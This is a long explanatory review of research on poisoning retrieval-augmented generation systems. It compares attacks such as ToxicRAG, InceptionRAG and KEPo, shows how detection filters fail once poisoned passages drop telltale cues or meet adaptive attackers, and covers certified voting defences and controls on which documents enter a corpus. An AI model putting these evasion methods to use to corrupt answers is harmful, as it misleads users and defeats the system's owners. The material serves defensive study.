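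Divide and Doubt makes its five passages less alike and uses one of them to question the evidence for the correct answer. The researchers tested it on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Against systems with no defence, it was no stronger than PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, where both succeeded about 90% of the time. It did better than PoisonedRAG against a few defences. Against TrustRAG, which looks for clusters of similar passages, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 2% of HotpotQA questions and Divide and Doubt on 29%.

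The advantage was less consistent on Natural Questions, where PoisonedRAG did better in 9 of 27 comparisons. Since the attacker could fill all five places in the search results, neither test shows how well the attack would work when correct evidence is plentiful.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also changed the retriever. With Contriever, 86% of the poisoned passages reached the top five, but with a version of the older Dense Passage Retrieval encoder, only 43% did. The average attack success rate fell from 59% to 41%. Part of a system's resistance can come from its retriever, though an owner would need to check that a replacement finds the genuine documents equally well.

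ToxicRAG targets each question with a single document that tells a false story about how the accepted answer came to be replaced. The attack worked on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but its main tests used very small corpora. The Natural Questions corpus had only 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of it was poisoned. The success rate was lowest, at 61–63%, on MS-MARCO, which had 9,139 clean passages.

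In a separate test with up to 100,000 HotpotQA passages, ToxicRAG's success varied less with corpus size than the success of one version of CorruptRAG. Each result comes from a single run, and the methods may not have been tested on the same questions. The study is good evidence that one well-written document can be enough for an attack to succeed, but the 91% figure is a poor estimate for a corpus of normal size.

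With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the InceptionRAG attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions and 90% of HotpotQA questions, even though at least eight of the ten passages were genuine. Neither of its two poisoned passages states the false answer. The model infers that answer by combining them, so a filter that checks passages one at a time may find nothing wrong with either.

These high rates also depend on the attacker being able to put up to 25 trial questions to the target system for each planned attack and adjust the passages after a failure. Without those adjustments, success fell to 50% on Natural Questions, 65% on HotpotQA and 22% on MS-MARCO. Limiting how often users can ask questions would probably not help much, because successful attacks needed only two to four trials on average.

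*InceptionRAG* also proposes a defence in which the model answers from each passage separately and the system returns the majority answer. This reduced the attack's success because the model could no longer combine the two poisoned passages. It also noticeably reduced accuracy on questions that need facts from several documents, since the model could not combine genuine passages either.

KEPo targets GraphRAG systems. Unlike ordinary RAG, these use a language model to extract people, things and the relationships between them from the documents, link them in a graph and summarise groups of related items. Local search finds the individual items closest to a question, while global search ranks the group summaries.

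This processing weakens older attacks. PoisonedRAG succeeded 80% of the time on ordinary RAG, but only 40% in GraphRAG's local search and 11% in its global search, because the part of a poisoned text that repeats the question contains no relationship to extract, and the false claim has few links to the rest of the graph. KEPo connects the claim to genuine facts by presenting it as the latest stage in an invented history. It succeeded 72% of the time in local search and 32% in global search, but did no better than PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG. In LightRAG, another graph-based system, KEPo's success rates were broadly similar whether Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 wrote the answers.

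Part of graph-based retrieval's apparent resistance therefore came from testing it with older attacks that were not designed for it. Korn's agentic and recursive systems may also be less resistant than they appeared, because the texts used to test them were not tailored to either design. Korn treats the measured rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who tailored the texts could achieve. Global search did keep some real protection, because a single text can do little to change the summary of a large group. The new attack succeeded against global search only 10% of the time on MuSiQue, one of KEPo's three data sets.

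CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and KEPo present the false answer as newer than the true one, and the doubting passage in Divide and Doubt refers to a later or independent check. Correct texts offer only limited protection against this, because the model may conclude that they are all outdated. A date helps only if it comes from the system's own records, since an attacker can write any date into a document.

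### Poisoning compared with ordinary decay

A corpus also picks up errors without an attacker, as policies change and staff make mistakes. Korn uses the plain false passages to represent such errors. Each one supports the same wrong answer as the matching CorruptRAG text, so comparing the two rounds shows how much the attack's design adds. The rates cover questions that each system answered correctly on the clean corpus.

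| Design | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 28.0% | 45.5% |

The agentic design is a good choice if honest errors are the main worry, because it cuts their effect by about two-thirds and adds only about five seconds per answer. It is much less reassuring against a deliberate attack. In plain RAG, poisoning succeeded on 472 questions only with the CorruptRAG text and on 10 only with the plain passage. Real errors may be less harmful than the plain passages that stand in for them, since a language model wrote each false passage after seeing the question.

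Ordinary errors can be worse in another respect, because a real mistake may overwrite the only correct copy, whereas Korn left the correct passages in the corpus. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested something close to this in *RAGSTRESS*. They used a language model to turn multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles, then made 12 corrupted versions of each. In most of their tests, the retriever could return only one kind of corrupted article, so no correct version competed with it.

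Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of the questions correctly. With the clean articles, it reached 98.6%, partly because each article had been written from a test question. With articles containing factual errors, it fell to 27%, which was worse than using no retrieval at all. Articles that asserted something false did much more harm than those with altered figures or uninformative filler. Depending on the test, false statements overturned 25% to 72% of the answers that clean articles had made possible.

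These percentages cannot be compared directly with Korn's, and Yang and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks. Together, the studies suggest that an ordinary error is less persuasive than a deliberate attack when correct evidence is present, but can do serious damage when it replaces that evidence.

Yang and colleagues also searched the whole collection, with clean and corrupted articles mixed. About 79% of the retrieved articles were corrupted, but the model sometimes received a clean one too. They warn against treating accuracy on such a mixture as the worst case. A company's system can score well on average and still have a few questions for which no correct document remains.

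### Which models the tests cover

The choice of model matters too, but studies differ on which models are safer. RAG Security Bench tested ten models against the same attacks and found all of them vulnerable, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the rest. InceptionRAG found that larger models were easier to mislead: attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Natural Questions and 46% of the time against Llama-2-7B. Those two models also differ in age and maker, so size may not be the reason.

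Both findings could be right, because a stronger model may be better both at rejecting a false statement that conflicts with other passages and at drawing the false conclusion that InceptionRAG's two passages imply. Yang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy without retrieval did not predict how well it handled corrupted documents, so owners cannot choose a resistant model by its score on a general benchmark.

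None of these seven studies includes the leading models of late 2026. Korn used only GPT-5-mini, while ToxicRAG and Divide and Doubt used only small open models. The strongest model tested is probably Claude Opus 4.6, which Yang and colleagues tested on ordinary errors, not attacks. A newer model could do better or worse than any of these. Owners who keep their test questions and poisoned documents can run them on a new model before switching to it.

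## Filters for retrieved passages and provable limits on harm

An owner who cannot change the model or enlarge the corpus can still filter the passages retrieved for each question, blocking any that look suspicious before they reach the model. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) call this the dominant published defence against RAG poisoning. Filtering is easy to add to an existing system, but it can work only if poisoned passages differ from clean ones in a way software can measure.

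### What the filters look for

The simplest filters look for improbable wording. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity combines these probabilities for a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

A passage has a perplexity of 20 if a language model assigns each token a probability of 1/20. Nonsense scores much higher, so a limit on perplexity can catch the unnatural passages used in the first attacks on search systems. Fluent poisoned passages often fall within the limit. Kumar and Sahaym set a limit using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and it missed every PoisonedRAG passage in their Natural Questions test.

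RAGuard, the filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), measures perplexity on separate parts of each passage and checks for text that is unusually similar to the question. Very high similarity is suspicious because attackers have to match the question to get their text retrieved, but a legitimate passage that answers the question well can also be very similar to it.

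Other filters look for near-copies. An attacker who has a language model write five passages for one question tends to get five similar texts, and *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes their vectors as forming tight clusters. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits the retrieved passages into two groups by their vectors and removes a group whose members are too alike. RAGDefender, from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), also groups passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, it took about 19 milliseconds per question on an ordinary processor, compared with 125 for TrustRAG's grouping stage and 487 for RAGuard.

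A single poisoned passage has no near-copies, so Zhou and colleagues added a second stage, in which the model writes down relevant information from its training and compares it with the passages. In their test on HotpotQA, with one PoisonedRAG passage per question and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 54% with the first stage alone and 13% with both. The second stage may help much less in a company, because the model needs documents to give the retailer's returns period, whereas it could answer 57% of the HotpotQA questions without any.

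Filters can also block passages that contradict the rest, which works only if clean passages on the same point outnumber poisoned ones. Or they can treat some sources as more reliable than others, which requires a record of each passage's source that the attacker cannot forge.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that examines the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt, instead of the retrieved passages. The detector was trained on activations from both correct and poisoned answers. It caught about 98% of poisoned answers and flagged about 1% of correct ones. To use it, an owner needs access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models rarely give, and examples of successful attacks to train it on. A new kind of attack may require new examples.

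### A cue in the test sets

PoisonedRAG's published code places the target question, word for word, at the start of every poisoned passage. Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the filters depended on this cue. For 40 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, they put five poisoned passages per question into a corpus of 24,295 documents and ran each filter on the top ten results. They then deleted the opening question from each poisoned passage, changed nothing else, and repeated the test.

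One of their measures was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen poisoned passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Without the question, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate, the share of poisoned passages it let through, rose from 0.191 to 0.763.

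| Filter | Poison missed, with the question | Clean blocked | Poison missed, without the question | Clean blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| A search for the question's own words | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

The researchers included the last row to see how far a program could get by checking only whether a passage contained the question. It is not a real defence, but it did better than RAGuard on the usual kind of poison.

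Without the question, the attack was only slightly less effective in this test, because the retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages. The drop would probably be larger in a larger corpus, since about half of the plain false claims in the PoisonedRAG experiments did not rank in the top five results.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because the five passages for each question still resembled one another. But removing near-copies can remove every passage. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on only the top five results, with the question in place, poison filled all five places for 86 of 100 questions. For 84 questions, the filter left the model with no passages.

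They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the target question. Five used poison with a different giveaway, such as a repeated fragment or an unusual length. In one of those five, word count alone separated poisoned from clean passages with an AUROC of 0.999. Two used poison with neither the target question nor another giveaway, and for the other six the published material was not enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would actually use.

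The study is small, and the researchers acknowledge its limits. They used 40 evaluation questions per corpus, one retriever without re-ranking, and four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, whereas other research often uses millions. They rebuilt seven of the published defences themselves, including RAGuard. An earlier draft reported that another filter blocked most clean passages, but that result came from an error in their own version of the filter. In 15 of their 16 combinations of corpus and attack, they generated the poison themselves from published templates.

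The Natural Questions test is the exception because it used the original PoisonedRAG passages. RAGuard's miss rate roughly quadrupled after one deletion, which is unlikely to be chance, but an owner should not expect the same percentages elsewhere. Testers can check in a few minutes whether their own poison repeats the question, and should include some test documents that do not.

### Good ranking with a useless threshold

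A filter usually blocks every passage that scores above a threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when the threshold no longer catches poison. Suppose a filter scores clean passages below 0.1 and the poison in its test set above 0.9, and the owner sets the threshold at 0.5. If another attacker's passages score between 0.2 and 0.4, they still rank above every clean passage, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the filter blocks none of them.

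Kumar and Sahaym saw this happen with their own filter. In their medical corpus, the poisoned passages were much shorter than the clean ones. After they made the lengths match, the filter still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its normal threshold it missed 98.6% of the poison. With a threshold low enough to block 5% of clean passages, it missed 32.1%. An owner could recover much of the protection by lowering the threshold, but would first have to discover that the filter had failed.

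When the researchers removed both the length difference and the question, the AUROC dropped to 0.503, which is close to chance, so lowering the threshold cannot help. Many of those attacks would have failed anyway, because the retriever returned only 18% of the altered passages.

A threshold can also be too strict. In the financial corpus, TrustRAG's first stage missed only 0.9% of the poison but blocked 66.5% of the clean passages. Owners therefore need both error rates at the threshold they intend to use. They can measure the false-positive rate on their own documents, but the miss rate is harder to know because it depends on poison that attackers may not have written yet.

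### Base rates and the cost of blocking

Even a filter with good error rates will block more clean passages than poisoned ones if poison is rare. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 passages, 100 of them poisoned, and the owner runs the whole corpus through a filter that catches 80% of poisoned passages and blocks 5% of clean ones. The filter will block 80 poisoned passages and 4,995 clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
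|---|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Blocked | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Let through | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |

Of the 5,075 blocked passages, 80 (1.6%) are poisoned, so a reviewer checking them all would read about 62 clean passages for every poisoned one.

The same filter would look far better in a benchmark where five of the ten retrieved passages are poisoned. On average, it would block four poisoned passages and 0.25 clean ones, so 94% of what it blocked would be poison. But most users ask questions that nobody has attacked. If all ten passages are clean and the errors are independent, the filter blocks at least one passage for 40% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That often does no harm, but the blocked passage might be the only one that gives the returns period.

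Detectors that check answers have the same problem. If one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector with RevPRAG's error rates would flag 98 poisoned answers and 999 correct ones in every 100,000, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a passage is poisoned. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

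p ≥ 1/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false block. Kumar and Sahaym take this rule from older work on classification. If the two mistakes cost the same, ρ is 1 and the owner should block passages that are at least 50% likely to be poisoned. If a miss costs 20 times as much, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%.

In the example with 100,000 passages, blocking the whole flagged group is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 62 times as harmful as a false block. That could be true for the procedure for changing where someone's salary is paid, but is very unlikely to be for the canteen's opening hours. An owner could reasonably use different thresholds for different topics.

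The rule works only if p is a realistic probability, and a filter's score often isn't one. If half the passages in a test set are poisoned, a score of 0.9 may correctly mean odds of 9 to 1 that a passage is poisoned. If only one passage in 1,000 is poisoned in live use, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%. The owner has to estimate how common poison is before using the score in the rule, and usually has little to base that estimate on.

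The benchmarks provide little evidence of how well the rule works. Kumar and Sahaym compared a fixed threshold of 0.5 with thresholds based on cost in 26 combinations of corpus and attack. In 12 of them, every version of the rule made the same decisions. In five of the 12, this was inevitable because the costs were equal. In the other seven, the filter's scores were so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold made no difference.

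### Answering from one passage at a time

Another approach is to limit how much any one passage can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage, and software combines the answers. A poisoned passage cannot cause the model to treat the other passages as out of date, because the model never processes them together.

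A simple vote shows how this can give a guarantee. Suppose the retailer's assistant gets one answer about the returns period from each of nine passages, seven for 30 days and two for 14. If an attacker changes one of the seven correct passages to 14 days, 30 days still wins by 6 to 3.

| Correct passages rewritten | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
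| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each rewritten passage reduces the lead by two votes. Two corrupted passages cannot change the result, however the attacker writes them, but three can. An attacker who can only add passages pushes out the lowest-ranked ones, which may not all have been correct, so the result can be safer than the table shows.

Voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, because "30 days" and "you have a month" would count as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for free text. One extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. With the standard settings and ten usable answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two answers, so one poisoned passage cannot introduce a keyword by itself.

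The other method combines the answers one token at a time. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

The researchers certify an answer by working out every response that a given number of corrupted passages could cause and checking that all of them are correct. Ordinary attack tests lack this guarantee, because a better attack than the one tested might have succeeded. Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question through Google Search and allowed the attacker to add one. The table's short-answer results are for the keyword method.

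| Test | Model | Correct without an attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Mistral-7B | 81% | 71% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Mistral-7B | 71% | 38% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Mistral-7B | 61% | 26% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 56% | 31% |

The token method achieved certified accuracy of 31% to 37% on RealtimeQA and 29% to 36% on Natural Questions. Ordinary RAG had no certified accuracy, because one passage could in principle change any answer.

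An answer without a certificate may still survive an attack. Under two known attacks, Mistral-7B with the keyword method answered 72% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions correctly. A better attack could lower that figure, but not below the certified 38% with one added passage. The certified figures are lower when the attacker can rewrite an existing passage, falling for Mistral-7B from 71% to 59% on multiple choice and from 38% to 28% on short-answer RealtimeQA.

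### What the certificate depends on

The certificate holds only up to a chosen number of corrupted passages, and RobustRAG does not stop an attacker from adding more. Xiang and colleagues say the task makes sense only if useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. When five of the ten passages were corrupted, certified accuracy fell to zero.

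Web searches often meet this condition, but a company's corpus may not. If only one policy document states the returns period, one false notice ties the vote and two give the false answer a majority. This may also be why KeywordAgg, which combines separate answers in a similar way, did badly in the HotpotQA comparison with five poisoned passages.

Researchers also calculate the certificate in advance, using clean passages and known correct answers. A live system has neither, so it cannot certify a particular answer for a customer. The calculation can't help an owner who suspects the corpus is already poisoned, because it would treat the poisoned passages as clean.

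Isolation also has practical drawbacks. Xiang and colleagues tested questions that one passage can answer and left those that need several passages for later work. Putting passages into small groups lets the model combine some facts, but one poisoned passage then affects its whole group. In their tests, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

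Reducing long answers to keywords loses a lot of detail. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers only to choose which passages to keep. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict each other, and the main model reads those passages in full. If passages 1, 3 and 4 give the returns period as 30 days and passages 2 and 5 give it as 14, the main model reads only 1, 3 and 4. If two sets tie for largest, the software picks the one with higher-ranked passages.

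The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained a hidden instruction. The biography scores, from 0 to 100, come from a model acting as judge.

| Test | System | No attack | Top passage corrupted | Tenth passage corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, correct | Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
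| Biographies, score | Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG has a clear advantage on biographies, where it loses almost nothing when there is no attack. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements without instructions.

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. RobustRAG certifies individual questions, while ReliabilityRAG proves that the chance of choosing a set with no poisoned passages approaches 100% as the number of passages grows, provided the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the contradiction model makes few enough mistakes. For 15 passages with three corrupted, one choice of the theorem's constants requires the model to find false contradictions in fewer than about 2% of clean pairs and to miss fewer than about 25% of the contradictions between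 clean and poisoned answers.

It isn't clear that the contradiction model is this accurate. It scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, but those tests measure how well it sorts pairs into three categories, so the scores can't be converted directly into the error rates in the theorem. The proof also assumes that errors are independent, but a poisoned passage worded to avoid obviously contradicting one clean passage would probably avoid obviously contradicting others too.

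Shen and colleagues simulated shorter lists, assuming 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones. The chosen set almost never contained poison until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were malicious. If the contradiction model made no mistakes, the method would work whenever fewer than half the passages were malicious.

The contradiction filter can make things worse once half the passages are poisoned. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of it on the Natural Questions results, which could contain up to five poisoned passages out of ten. It missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages and blocked 45.8% of the clean ones. The poisoned passages all agreed with each other, so they probably often made up most of the largest consistent set.

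ReliabilityRAG also treats search rank as a sign of reliability. This is reasonable for web search, since search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation of their rankings. It is much less reasonable for a company's vector search, where rank only measures similarity to the question and an attacker can often reach first place. Xiang and colleagues rely on neither rank nor timestamps because attackers can manipulate them, which is the safer approach for an ordinary company corpus.

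The calculation for longer lists shows how much rank matters. Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs from 50 passages, favouring higher ranks, then answer from each pair and combine the results. If poisoned passages have 10% of the total weight, a pair is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The chance that at least half of the pairs are clean is then at least

1 − exp(−2 · 20 · (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 98%.

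With the weights in their experiments, the top passage carries about 10% of the total weight. By the same formula, the lower bound falls to about 62% if poisoned passages hold the top two places and to 3% if they hold the top three. The true chances are higher than these bounds, but three well-placed poisoned passages nearly eliminate the guarantee.

### Using a filter as one layer

The best recent results are a good reason to add a filter. *GuardRAG* (2026), which came too late for the survey of 21 evaluations, reports a filter that removed at least 95% of poisoned passages on average and no more than 10% of clean ones. With the filter in place, one of the attacks succeeded 0.8% to 8% of the time on average, depending on the question set. When Kumar and Sahaym gave the published code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender five genuine passages and five poisoned ones each, TrustRAG removed 98% of the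 poison and RAGDefender removed 83%, even without the question cue.

Xu and colleagues make the opposing case, that filters look for abnormal text while recent attacks use fluent text that suits the corpus. They also found that few researchers had tested their defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works. When Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter this way, 97.7% of the attacker's passages got through. Shen and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume, as TrustRAG does, that poisoned passages will form a separate cluster, because attackers would try to make them resemble clean ones.

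These positions concern different attackers, so they conflict less than they seem to. A filter can stop someone who uses a published tool unchanged or floods the corpus with near-copies. It offers much less protection against a patient attacker who needs only one well-written passage. Some detectors also fail completely once an attacker adds more passages, as the score-gap results showed.

In the invented staff-policy test, the attack succeeded 30% of the time. RAGuard missed 19.1% of poisoned passages when they contained the question and 76.3% when they didn't. If a filter had the same miss rates in the staff-policy test, and its misses were unrelated to which false claims the model would repeat, the attack's success rate would fall to about 6% with the question in the poison and 23% without it. An owner who tested only poison containing the question would therefore badly overestimate the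 filter's protection.

A filter that takes little compute is worth having if it rarely blocks the owner's genuine documents, but the owner shouldn't relax any other control because of it. The software should log every blocked passage and warn the user when too little text remains to answer the question. Otherwise, an attacker could use the filter to suppress genuine documents unnoticed, for example by adding near-copies of a policy so that the whole group looks suspicious.

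No filter of this kind can distinguish a genuine notice of a new returns period from a forged one, so the retailer still has to know who issued the notice.

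## Deciding which documents may enter the corpus

Admission is the decision to let a document into the corpus and use it in answers. Researchers have studied attacks on the corpus far more than ways to protect it. In 42 of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, the attacker starts by adding or changing stored content. Only four of the 56 defence studies focus on stored content, two on protecting it and two on tracing bad answers back to it. Another 12 defences act during retrieval, 21 act after it, and the remaining 19 protect confidential material.

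The counts omit secondary contributions, because Xu and colleagues classify each study only by its main one, and they omit studies published after the search ended in April 2026. They also cover only research on RAG security, which leaves out the file permissions, approval procedures and version histories that companies have long had for other reasons. Owners can use all of these against poisoning, but little published evidence shows how well they work against someone trying to get around them.

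### Five properties of a document

An owner who asks whether a document is trustworthy is asking several questions at once.

| Property | Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Is it about what the user asked? | The retriever's score |
| Authentic | Does it come unchanged from the source it names? | A signature, or the source system's login records |
| Approved | Has someone with authority accepted it for this use? | An approval record |
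| Current | Is it the version now in force? | Version history and dates |
| True | Is what it says correct? | Evidence from outside the document |

A document can be relevant, authentic, approved, current or accurate, and none of these properties guarantees the next. A forged notice about a 14-day return period is relevant to a customer's question but not authentic, even if it carries the returns manager's name. The manager's draft proposing 45 days is authentic, but nobody has approved it. The old 60-day policy was approved but is no longer current. A supplier's latest data sheet, which the purchasing team has approved, may say that a laptop battery lasts 14 hours when it lasts eight.

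The last step is different for rules and for facts. The return period is whatever the retailer has properly decided, so a current, approved policy is usually also true. But a laptop's battery life doesn't depend on what the retailer approves, so for claims like that, somebody has to test the laptop or find an independent source.

A digital signature helps only with authenticity. It proves that the holder of a private key signed exactly this text, so it reveals any later change. If the returns manager mistypes 30 as 14 and signs the page, the signature will be valid despite the error.

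Approval by experts has a similar limit. Liu, Che and Li, in *TrustRAG: Blockchain-Enhanced RAG via Committee-Based Credibility Scoring*, propose that a committee of experts score each document before a system uses it. (Their system is unrelated to the TrustRAG filter.) They state that a high score records the committee's endorsement and does not mean the content is correct or safe.

Liu, Che and Li also describe the two admission systems that Xu and colleagues count. In D-RAG, experts vote on new material without knowing who proposed it. Proof-Carrying Answers attaches a signature and a proof of origin to each passage, and omits any claim whose passages fail the check. This check would stop a passage that someone had slipped into the index, but not a false page from a registered source.

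### What each control stops

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording who added each document, when, and under what authority. It also recommends reviewing outside documents and auditing the corpus periodically. The table lists the main controls an owner can combine.

| Control | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of sources, each with a named owner | Write paths that everyone has forgotten | False content from a listed source |
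| Least-privilege write access (only the rights each person needs) | Edits by people with no reason to make them | Misuse of a legitimate account |
| Separate author and approver | One person publishing alone | Two people working together, or one with two accounts |
| Tiers of source trust | A forum post counting as much as the official policy | False content from a trusted source |
| Quarantine for outside content | Immediate use of whatever arrives | Anything a reviewer wrongly accepts |
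| Extraction checks | Text that the model reads and the approver cannot see | False statements in plain view |
| Version control | Unrecorded changes, and confusion over which version counts | A bad version that someone approved |
| Expiry dates | Old documents that nobody withdrew | New false documents |
| Separate index for untrusted material | Outside text in answers about pay or safety | Poison in answers that do use that index |

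Approval should apply to only one version of a page, because otherwise someone could get a harmless page approved and add harmful content later. When a document expires, the system should warn the document's owner before removing it, since it may be the only correct source on its subject.

Software has to enforce the tiers. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied a service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. When they listed trusted websites in the model's instructions and asked it to prefer them, the share of citations from those sites rose only from 12% to 21%.

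A scoring formula can enforce tiers, but the numbers need checking. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives each retrieved document a score of

trust = 0.45 · provenance + 0.35 · consistency + 0.20 · relevance

and drops those below 0.35. Consistency measures agreement with other documents. Provenance is 1 for a curated source and 0.5 for an unknown one. A document from a curated source therefore scores at least 0.45, and the formula can never drop it, even if every other document contradicts it.

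An unknown source gets 0.225 for provenance, so a relevance of 0.625 is enough to pass with no support from other documents. Attackers can often achieve high relevance. In the experiments, sources the researchers had labelled as poisoned got a provenance of only 0.1, but an owner would not have that label in advance.

### When the approver and the model read different text

An approver usually opens a file in Word or Excel, while the model receives text a program has extracted from it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used programs that extract text from Office files. In 19 kinds of location, at least one program extracted text that a person would not see in the normal view. In another 12, at least one omitted text that a person would see.

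One of Li's examples is a manual with the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in the page footer. A person sees the limit, but some programs skip footers, so the model never receives it. Another is a spreadsheet that shows figures in thousands, so it displays a total of $1,000 while the extracted text contains 1,000,000. Neither file contains hidden instructions, so a prompt-injection detector would find nothing.

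Li built five kinds of misleading file and tried them on eight chat assistants and coding agents in October 2026. The files worked in 64% of 400 trials. In a separate test, Li gave three current models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) only the extracted text from four of the five kinds. All three gave the misleading answer every time. A better model is unlikely to help when the extraction program has already lost or changed the evidence. Li tested uploaded files, but RAG systems often use the same kind of extraction software to fill an index.

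Deleting hidden text solves only part of the problem. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) points out that most mismatches between what a document displays and what software extracts from it leave both values in the file. Some of the features involved, such as hidden columns and image descriptions, are also common in honest documents. Five of them each appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of the ordinary files sampled, so rejecting every file that has one would block a lot of genuine material. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) found similar mismatches in PDFs, even with a program designed to filter out hidden text.

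The simplest remedy is to show approvers the extracted text beside the page as it normally appears, and to record their approval of the extracted text. Li also proposes a program called Prism, which follows the file format's display rules to work out what a person would see. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the rules don't specify something, such as the reading order of text boxes on a slide, Prism compares the output of several display programs and reports any differences.

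### How ContextNest records approval and versions

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open specification that combines several of these controls. PromptOwl develops the software. Misha Sulpovar, who designed and ran the experiments, has a financial interest in the company, and the other three authors declare none.

Suppose an employee at the retailer writes a new returns policy. ContextNest stores it as a text file with a header that gives its author, version and status. The assistant cannot use the policy while its status is "draft".

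The software then looks up the steward, the person responsible for the document. It checks first for a steward of the document itself, then of its folder, then of one of its tags, and finally of the whole collection. A steward can be a viewer, an editor or a reviewer. Viewers can only read, editors can also make changes, and reviewers can also approve or reject changes. Reviewers cannot approve versions they wrote themselves, but this rule is off by default. Until the owner switches it on, the software approves every new document automatically.

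Each version also gets a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its text. Changing a single character produces a different hash. ContextNest links the versions in a chain:

chain hash of version n = SHA-256(chain hash of version n − 1, content hash, version number, editor, time)

SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate hashes. If someone changes version 2 from 30 days to 14, its content hash no longer matches the record. Updating the recorded hash to match changes the chain hash of version 2, which then no longer fits version 3. The same happens if someone changes the editor's name or the date.

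The hashes use no secret key, so someone who can rewrite the whole store could calculate a new, consistent chain. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access can change both the content and the hashes. The owner should therefore keep recent hashes somewhere that person cannot reach. The paper lists a test of tamper detection as planned and gives no results.

Whenever someone publishes a document, ContextNest records a checkpoint, which lists the version and chain hash of every published document at that moment. If a customer disputes an answer from 3 March, the retailer can reconstruct which policies were in force that day. The audit trace adds which version the assistant read and when, and who wrote that version. This also helps the retailer trace a wrong answer.

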